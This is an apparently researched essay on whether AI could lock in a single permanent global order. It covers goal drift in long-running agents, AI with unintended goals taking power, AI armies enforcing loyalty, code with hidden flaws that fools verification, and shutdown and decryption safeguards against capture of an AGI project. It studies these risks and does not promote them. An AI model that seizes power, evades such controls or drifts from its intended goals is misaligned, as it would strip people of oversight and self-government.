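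*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the model's memory was. The survey also lists memory compression as one way an agent's goals can drift. AGI may not have these weaknesses, but even rare failures would threaten an institution meant to last a million years.

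Before drift becomes a problem, somebody has to give an AI the intended goals, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for a global order. It would need only human-level AI with roughly the right values, and it could use slow and expensive methods because no rival would be using faster ones. If the task still proves too hard, they expect AI with unintended goals to take power. That could also produce a single order with fixed values, though the AI might also struggle to control the goals of its successors.

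### Outlasting everyone else

Finnveden and colleagues then consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AIs as it wants. Its subjects could not bring it down by refusing to work, because it would not need their work. It would have to stop people from building weapons of worldwide destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving to found one in space. Since AIs would probably far outnumber people, the necessary surveillance would take only a small share of its output. It might not need to censor anyone, because its subjects' opinions could no longer threaten it.

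Natural disasters are a fairly small danger to an AI order. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk that they will end human civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of surviving them for a million years. An AI order should do better, because it would not depend on harvests and could keep copies of everything important around the world. Finnveden and colleagues see alien civilisations as the most likely threat to an order that lasted billions of years. Among threats on Earth, they are less sure about hacking, which might do more damage where power is highly centralised.

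### Feasible or likely?

The argument is mainly about technical feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues consider the parts about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift because they cannot rule out every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate it. Leaving aliens aside, they think a stable society could more likely than not last a trillion years, and they assign a probability of at least 20 percent to the claim that this is feasible. They do not say that anyone will build such a society, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders could not later change.

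They do give one general reason to expect stability eventually. If society has a fixed chance *p* of entering a stable state each year, the chance that it has done so after *n* years is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

At 0.1 percent a year, this is about 10 percent after a century, 63 percent after 1,000 years and 99 percent after 5,000.

The writer Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, makes a similar argument but also gives a reason to doubt it, which is that small chances of failure add up too. An AI that improves itself a billion times, with a one in a billion chance each time of corrupting its goals, has a 63 percent chance of corrupting them at least once. How long society spends in stable states therefore depends on how easily it can leave them. If society has a 0.1 percent chance each year of entering a stable state and the same chance of leaving one,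 it will spend half its time in stable states, which will last 1,000 years on average. If the yearly chance of leaving is instead one in a million, it will spend 99.9 percent of its time in them.

MacAskill thinks the chance of escaping such an order would fall over time, because rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before and half as risky, it has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the periods still double but the risk stays at 10 percent for each, the government is certain to fall eventually, but it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which is more than 10,000 years.

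Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard. Software is easier to edit than brains, so AI could at first make values change faster. He also thinks it would be surprising if, of all the creatures that have ever lived, present-day humans were the ones whose values lasted. This is a weak objection to lock-in, because somebody has to be alive when the technology for it arrives, but it is a fair reason not to assume that the lasting values will be ours.

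Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would get the power to lock in values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to MacAskill's 2022 book, he argues that only a sudden leap by one AI comes close to producing a permanent takeover, and he thinks such a leap unlikely. He worries more about well-meaning central powers. MacAskill wanted to limit competition between countries so that humanity could reflect before committing to any values, and Hanson replied that an authority strong enough to impose such limits could itself freeze values. His doubts are about how a single order would arise, so they give little reason to expect that one would change once established.

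In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He was "far from confident" in his reasoning, but considered lock-in a real possibility. He thought technology could remove ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change much more easily than it could remove competition between societies. A single global order would already have removed that competition.

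### Why an order might choose to stand still

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. If nothing new ever happened, its AIs would never have to apply old values to an unfamiliar case. If it never built better AI, the AIs that tested other AIs would always be as capable as the ones they tested. Even an incoherent set of values could survive if nobody was allowed to examine it.

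They do not expect every stable order to go this far, since they think technology alone is unlikely to change an AI's values. An order might ban moral philosophy but still allow technological research. Dai doubted that such an order could separate the two, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely. He also thought that how much value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was feasible. If lock-in required giving up 99 percent of the future's potential value, few rulers would have reason to want it.

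Moral philosophy might threaten such an order more than any other subject. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions that reflect seriously could reach similar conclusions wherever they start, for example if some form of moral realism is true. In that case, an order could keep unusual values only by refusing to reflect on them, so it would have to stagnate at least in philosophy. If reflection does not lead to similar conclusions, an order could allow it and still keep values that outsiders would find terrible.

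Rivals normally make it dangerous for an order to stand still. Tomasik notes that competing AIs might have to improve themselves quickly, even if this made their goals less reliable. Without rivals, an order could take as long as it liked over each change, or not change at all, without that danger, and this stagnation would make lock-in easier.

A ruler with a loyal AI army would seem completely secure, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, completely secure rulers welcome innovation because it raises tax revenue. But better AI could make that ruler less secure, since the new systems might not stay loyal. In the model, such a ruler would accept a risk of almost 1 percent of losing power in exchange for 1 percent more output. A ruler who took that risk every year would have a 37 percent chance of still being in power after a century, and about 1 chance in 21,000 after a thousand years. A ruler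 who hoped to last that long would have to refuse many profitable inventions.

Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with AGI to be so rich that people might gladly give up some further growth for stability. An order could therefore innovate rapidly for a few decades and then stop, and no one could predict this from its early record. However, an order would have a reason to keep innovating at least until it could reach other stars if it wanted their resources or meant to outlive the Earth, which the Sun will make uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years.

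### Would sclerosis bring the order down?

An order that stagnated might also decay. Hanson notes that the values of firms, cities and nations often change greatly, even though these institutions can in principle live forever, and that software rots even though it can be copied forever. He expects that a world government would be free to suppress dissent and that its politics would turn to fights over privileges. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that the first world government will promise more than it can deliver, leave people visibly worse off, and inspire less loyalty than nations, which unite against outsiders. He expects it to end badly, though he admits that a government without outside threats could more easily preserve itself even if it did harm.

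The history of premodern states offers some evidence that internal decay is dangerous. *The vulnerability of aging states* lists growing inequality and extractive institutions, which enrich a few at everyone else's expense, among the possible reasons older states were more likely to end. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside the society. Freedom from foreign attack would therefore not have been enough to preserve these states.

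Past states depended on soldiers who wanted pay and provinces that could stop sending taxes. An AI order might depend on neither. Its safety would depend on how much stronger it was than its subjects, and poverty would not necessarily change that. If it controlled 99 percent of the world's military strength and everyone's resources fell by half, it would still control 99 percent. Stagnation could therefore leave such an order poor for a very long time without bringing it down.

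The danger would be greater if the systems that kept the order stable decayed. Somebody has to replace their old computers, pay for the tests and understand the results. Hanson's comparison with software applies directly, because an AI order would largely consist of software. The institution could restore an old version of its AI, but after enough centuries that version might no longer work with the rest of its systems.

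### AI staff and old coalitions

If alignment worked, AI could remove much of the resistance that Olson and Mokyr described. Olson thought Soviet managers hid what their factories could produce, but an AI manager might have no reason to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Tomasik quotes, argues that AI avoids such conflicts of interest because "it was designed by the principal to specification". Skilled workers would have less to defend, since machines could already do their jobs, and a strike would threaten nobody.

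Property owners would remain, and they might be fewer and richer than today's unions and professions, which would help them organise. AI could also make lobbying cheaper for everyone. In the earlier example, where a $1 million campaign wins a group $20 million, one member would pay for it alone only if the group had fewer than 20 equal members. If AI cut the cost to $1,000, the limit would rise to 20,000. Five thousand small firms overpaying for a licensed product could then defend themselves, but a billion consumers still could not, because each would gain only two cents. Groups seeking new privileges would have the same low costs, so cheaper lobbying could make the problem better or worse.

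AI staff would serve whoever gave them instructions. MacAskill imagines a Soviet Union in which every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of Stalin. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders did not interfere. But Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. AI systems with no interests of their own would be less likely to form factions and would protect the people in power more reliably.

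Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites block inventions partly because they cannot count on compensation after losing power. AI might also remove this reason. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different aims could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. A landowning class could then let factories open, knowing that the AI would make later governments pay the promised compensation.

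The same technology could protect the privileges. British unions lost much of their power when voters elected a government that opposed them. If the founders of a global order wrote an industry's monopoly into an agreement that AI enforced, later voters might have no way to remove it. The risk would be especially high in a negotiated order that had kept its members' old privileges to win their consent.

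## Can a single order be built to keep changing?

AI that could enforce an industry's monopoly could also enforce rules meant to keep a global order open to change. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce the danger of stagnation by deliberately keeping an "internal ecology of different societies". The table lists possible substitutes for the five outside pressures he thought a singleton would lose.

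| Pressure from other states | Possible substitute inside one order | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| People emigrate | Free movement between self-governing regions | A way to leave the central government |
| Other societies set an example | Regions with different laws | An example of a different central government |
| Other states overtake a failing one | Regions or officials who compete for money or promotion | A judge other than the central government |
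| Science and technology arrive from abroad | Laboratories that work separately | Researchers beyond the reach of a worldwide ban |
| Other states invade or intervene | Elections, or founding rules that expire | An outside force to remove rulers who refuse to go |

### Regions and free movement

Self-governing regions can change a country's values by example. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, when no American state allowed it. Other western territories and states followed. By 1920, when the Constitution guaranteed women the vote nationwide, Americans had decades of experience to judge by.

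But regions may be unable to protect people whom the central government wants to reach. The northern US states had abolished slavery, or begun to, by the early nineteenth century, so people who escaped from the South had somewhere to go. In 1850 Congress required the free states to help return them. Thousands then went on to Canada, but under a single global order there would be no other country to escape to.

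Self-government can also protect bad laws. Southern states kept racial segregation for generations, until the federal government forced them to end it. Meanwhile, millions of black southerners moved north and west. Free movement helped many of them, though moving could mean leaving home and family behind. A global order might reasonably let regions choose most of their laws but stop any region from preventing people from leaving.

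### China's competing provinces

China since 1978 is the largest test of competition among regions under one ruling party. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu, 2011) describes China's system as regionally decentralised authoritarianism. The central government decides who holds office, while regional governments run most of the economy. Regional governments also start, negotiate and sometimes resist reforms.

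Even a leader who wants growth depends on millions of officials to produce it. If Beijing promotes the officials whose regions grow fastest, officials have a reason to try new policies, and Beijing can copy the ones that work. Each Chinese province had its own farms, factories and shops, so Beijing could compare it with its neighbours. Such comparisons were harder in the Soviet Union, where one ministry usually ran a whole industry and there was no similar ministry to compare it with.

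Some of China's most important reforms began locally. In 1978, farmers in a village in Anhui province secretly divided their collective's land among households. Provincial leaders tolerated the practice, and by the end of 1983 nearly all of rural China farmed this way. Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, began experimenting with foreign investment in 1980, before most of the country was allowed to.

Xu cites an estimate that productivity growth accounted for 11 percent of China's economic growth before 1978 and more than 40 percent afterwards. Competition among regions can't explain all of that increase, because China also opened to foreign trade, allowed private business and had a great deal of technology to copy. Hong Kong, then under British rule, gave Shenzhen investors and an example to follow, and a global order would have no such neighbour.

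Officials who competed on growth also had reason to neglect goals Beijing did not measure, such as clean air, and to inflate their growth figures. In 2017 Liaoning province admitted that it had falsified economic data for years. *The Institutional Foundations of China's Reforms and Development*, an earlier version of Xu's paper, attributes China's successes and its grave problems to the same system of government.

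The competition changed China's economy more than its ruling values. A provincial leader could win promotion by attracting a car factory, but not by legalising an opposition party. A global order that copied this system might therefore keep improving its techniques while its values ossified.

Beijing could also end the contest without abolishing any provinces, by promoting officials for loyalty instead of growth or by taking away the money they needed for experiments. A 1994 tax reform raised the central government's share of revenue from 22 to 56 percent in one year. This showed how quickly the centre could take back resources, although it did not end regional competition, since rapid growth continued. According to INET, an institute that supports economic research, Xu's theory predicts that regional competition can solve officials' incentive problems only for a time.

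### Who can end the competition?

A central government that permits internal competition can usually withdraw its permission. It is most tempted to do so when a region's success shows that central policy has failed, which is also when everyone else most needs to see the result. The possibility of withdrawal can discourage people from experimenting at all. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million and would return $150 million if the government let it continue, but nothing otherwise. It is worth starting only if the chance of continued permission is above two thirds.

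Regions are safer if they can defend themselves, as the domains of Tokugawa Japan could. But regions strong enough to defeat the central government could also fight one another, which would bring back the danger of war that the order was supposed to remove. The order would also no longer be a singleton under Bostrom's definition.

AI might make the promise binding without arming the regions. Like Finnveden and colleagues, Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, discusses jointly built machines that enforce an agreement, which he calls "treaty bots". A central government and its regions could build such machines to protect each region's right to make its own laws. Both sides would need to be sure that nobody had hidden a flaw in the machines.

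That is hard even with ordinary software. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write code that seemed to verify nuclear warheads honestly but also accepted fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winner's program secretly changed how much of the measurement data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. Assadi also notes that advanced AI systems may be nearly as hard to inspect as human brains.

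If treaty bots worked, their protection would be a kind of lock-in. The founders would have to define "region" and "citizen" in advance, and a mistake in those definitions could become permanent. If they gave rights only to biological humans, and later generations concluded that some digital minds could suffer, a rule against changing the definition would permanently exclude those minds while protecting existing citizens.

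### Founding rules that expire

Forethought would avoid some of these mistakes by making the first rules temporary. It argues that people could design a post-AGI world government much better after thinking about it for longer with AI's help. So it proposes that if the first AGI project might become a world government, the project should start under interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years.

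The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a quick success in the space race, and its allies wanted access to its technology. In 1964 they signed an interim agreement that gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later.

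Intelsat's temporary charter led its strongest member, the United States, to give up power peacefully. The permanent agreement that replaced it took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent, moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself, and made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems.

But the charter had no fixed expiry date. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966) committed members to seek a replacement by 1 January 1970 and kept the old terms in force until there was one. The replacement came three years late, and a member that liked the old terms could gain from delay. Those who disliked the terms could withdraw at three months' notice, though, which nobody could do under a single global order.

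The United States also accepted the deal because it expected its technological lead to shrink. It cared more about control early on than about influence later, when its bargaining position would be weaker anyway. Forethought acknowledges that a country expecting its AI lead to grow might refuse such a deal.

Competition changed Intelsat more than its charter did. Domestic and regional satellites took some of its business, then fibre-optic cables took more, and in 2001 its members privatised it. The treaty organisation, ITSO, survived to oversee the company's public service obligations. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) reports 149 member states and lists adaptability among the organisation's strengths.

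Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty with a firmer deadline. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The project would have nine founding members, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

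Other safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. Leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and nobody could decrypt the whole model without the consent of six founders. These safeguards would work as long as the United States needed the shared model, but not if it had secretly copied the model or could quickly build another.

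Five years may also be too long. If an intelligence explosion followed AGI as quickly as Forethought thinks possible, the interim board would be in charge when its power became irreversible. One could instead program the AI to stop obeying the board at the deadline. But if the members had not agreed on a successor by then, nobody would be in charge, and a member who expected to gain from the confusion would have a reason to block agreement.

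Forethought also wants each country's share of the votes to stay fixed, because AGI would make very rapid population growth possible. If votes followed population, a country could take control by creating billions of digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair. If a country with a tenth of the votes grew until it had half the world's people, each of its citizens would have a ninth of the voting power of a person elsewhere. A rule that prevents a takeover can also preserve an outdated balance of power, which is a good reason to review it regularly.

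### Allowing only approved kinds of change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's methods for keeping AI loyal could also serve an order that allowed some kinds of change and blocked the rest. It might resist coups, hacking and accidental drift, but accept the results of elections or moral reflection. Its AI army would obey the winner of an election and refuse any command to cancel the next one. Citizens could then remove a government even if they were too weak to overthrow it, which voters in many countries can't count on today.

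Even if the army protects elections, a government might still deny voters real choices by controlling what they hear beforehand, or by getting the AI models they consult to favour its views. The order would therefore also need independent sources of information, and the central government would be tempted to interfere with them, just as it would with regional experiments.

Moral reflection is harder to protect than voting because nobody can count it. Someone would have to decide whether a new view had come from a good argument or from manipulation. Strict rules for deciding this could exclude arguments the founders had never imagined. An eighteenth-century parliament, for example, might in good faith have entrusted moral questions to educated men of property, and so excluded almost everyone who was enslaved. Loose rules would allow more new arguments, but also more manipulation.

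### Hanson on competent world government

Hanson invented futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would best achieve them. He hopes it would be far more competent than existing governments. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that this competence could make a world government more dangerous.

Hanson expects a world government of the usual kind to be inept and to lack legitimacy, so it "probably wouldn't last long". A competent one might last, and do great harm if it had the wrong goal. His example is a futarchy whose goal is to survive as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It could keep them comfortable and prevent any rival from forming, while cultural change led people to have fewer and fewer children and humanity shrank towards extinction.

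In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak governments in the past left room for ways of life to compete, and so for cultures to adapt. More competent governments would widen the differences between places, since each place would gain more from good goals and lose more from bad ones. He expects this variety to help humanity in the long run, after a possibly painful transition, because some places would adapt very well.

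That reassurance depends on having many societies. Suppose a competent government has a 50 percent chance of choosing goals that its society can live with. If 20 societies choose independently, the chance that they all choose badly is about one in a million. If a single world government chooses for everyone, the chance of a bad choice is 50 percent.

Hanson treats competence as one quality, but a government can be good at staying in power and bad at almost everything else, as North Korea's is. AI could make that combination easier, because surveillance and policing may need less judgement than running an economy or revising a moral code. An inept world government might then be as hard to replace as a competent one. If ineptness did bring it down, the collapse could kill a great many people, as the collapse of Chinese dynasties did.

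### The costs of keeping rivals

If no design for a single order is fully reliable, keeping several independent powers may seem the obvious choice. But that choice has costs too, and the worst could exceed the cost of stagnation. Bostrom listed four problems that independent powers may be unable to solve:

- They may build weapons that could destroy everyone. Arms races are expensive even if no war follows.
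- They may use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.
- One power may gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm the rest or take most of the world's wealth.
- Competition may favour forms of life that almost nobody would want.

Nuclear weapons are the most familiar case. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) argues that deterrence could fail if a warning system malfunctions or a leader panics, and that this danger lasts as long as separate states hold nuclear arsenals. The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposed a small, federal world republic as a remedy. He thought it need not become tyrannical, because it would have no foreign enemies to justify conscription, martial law or suppressing dissent. But rulers can also invoke enemies at home, as Stalin did.

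Assadi examines the danger that competition will produce a future almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should.

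Digital minds could go through a faster version of this. If employers copied whichever minds worked hardest, those minds might gradually lose every trait that did not help them work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might even stop being conscious. If technology then stopped advancing, the winning way of life could remain dominant indefinitely. Competition between independent powers could therefore also end in fixed values, without any ruler choosing them.

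Assadi distinguishes this from competition set up for a purpose, such as a market or an election. A global order could use such competition and stop it when it did harm. The power to stop it also makes internal competition unreliable, because an order with full control over competition cannot guarantee that it will continue.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an unchosen future: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, and weapons that so favour defence that a society can safely ignore its rivals. If such a future is certain without any of them, then

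*chance of an unchosen future ≥ a × b × c*

where *a* is the chance that no world government forms, *b* is the chance that strong cooperation also fails, and *c* is the chance that defence then has no strong advantage. If each is 50 percent, the danger is at least 12.5 percent. Assadi proposes no figures of his own. He uses the formula to show how confident one would have to be about at least one safeguard to dismiss the danger.

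In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares a future under one dominant AI with one under many. A dominant AI must have the right values from the start because nobody could correct it afterwards, whereas with many AIs, people could learn from mistakes and build better AIs. Millidge thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if asked to make GPT-4 safe without seeing any earlier model, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well.

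Many AIs could also restrain one another. A leading AI might defeat any single rival but lose to a coalition, as often happens to the strongest player in a strategy game. Millidge thinks such a balance could last indefinitely and is more likely than a singleton. The balance might not protect people, because AIs that devoted all their resources to growth could outcompete those that spent some on human welfare.

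Even a small difference in growth would matter eventually. Suppose two AIs each start with half the world's resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends enough on people to slow its growth to 9 percent. The generous AI's share falls to 29 percent after a century and to about 1 percent after five centuries. The generous AI might avoid this if defence were much easier than attack, since it could then keep what it had, or if it put off its generosity until it was safe.

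Millidge's balance of power could also lead back to a single order. The AIs might agree to divide the resources of space according to their strength instead of fighting forever. If they could enforce the agreement on everyone, one set of rules would again have final authority.

Assadi warns that creating a world government to avoid a future nobody chose would increase the risk of global tyranny, and suggests that promoting cooperation may be more promising. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and drew lots for places to fish. Each boat moved along one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Governments also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Neither agreement needed a world government, but breaking an agreement on AI might give someone the power to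 conquer the rest, which breaking either of these would not have done.

A compromise would be a world authority that controlled only the most dangerous weapons and protected people's right to leave their region. Regions could still overtake each other, attract each other's people and copy each other's laws, so most of the pressures Bostrom listed would remain. But the authority would have to be stronger than any region that wanted the forbidden weapons. Unless the regions could jointly cut off its money or shut down its machines, only its own restraint would keep it from taking over everything else.
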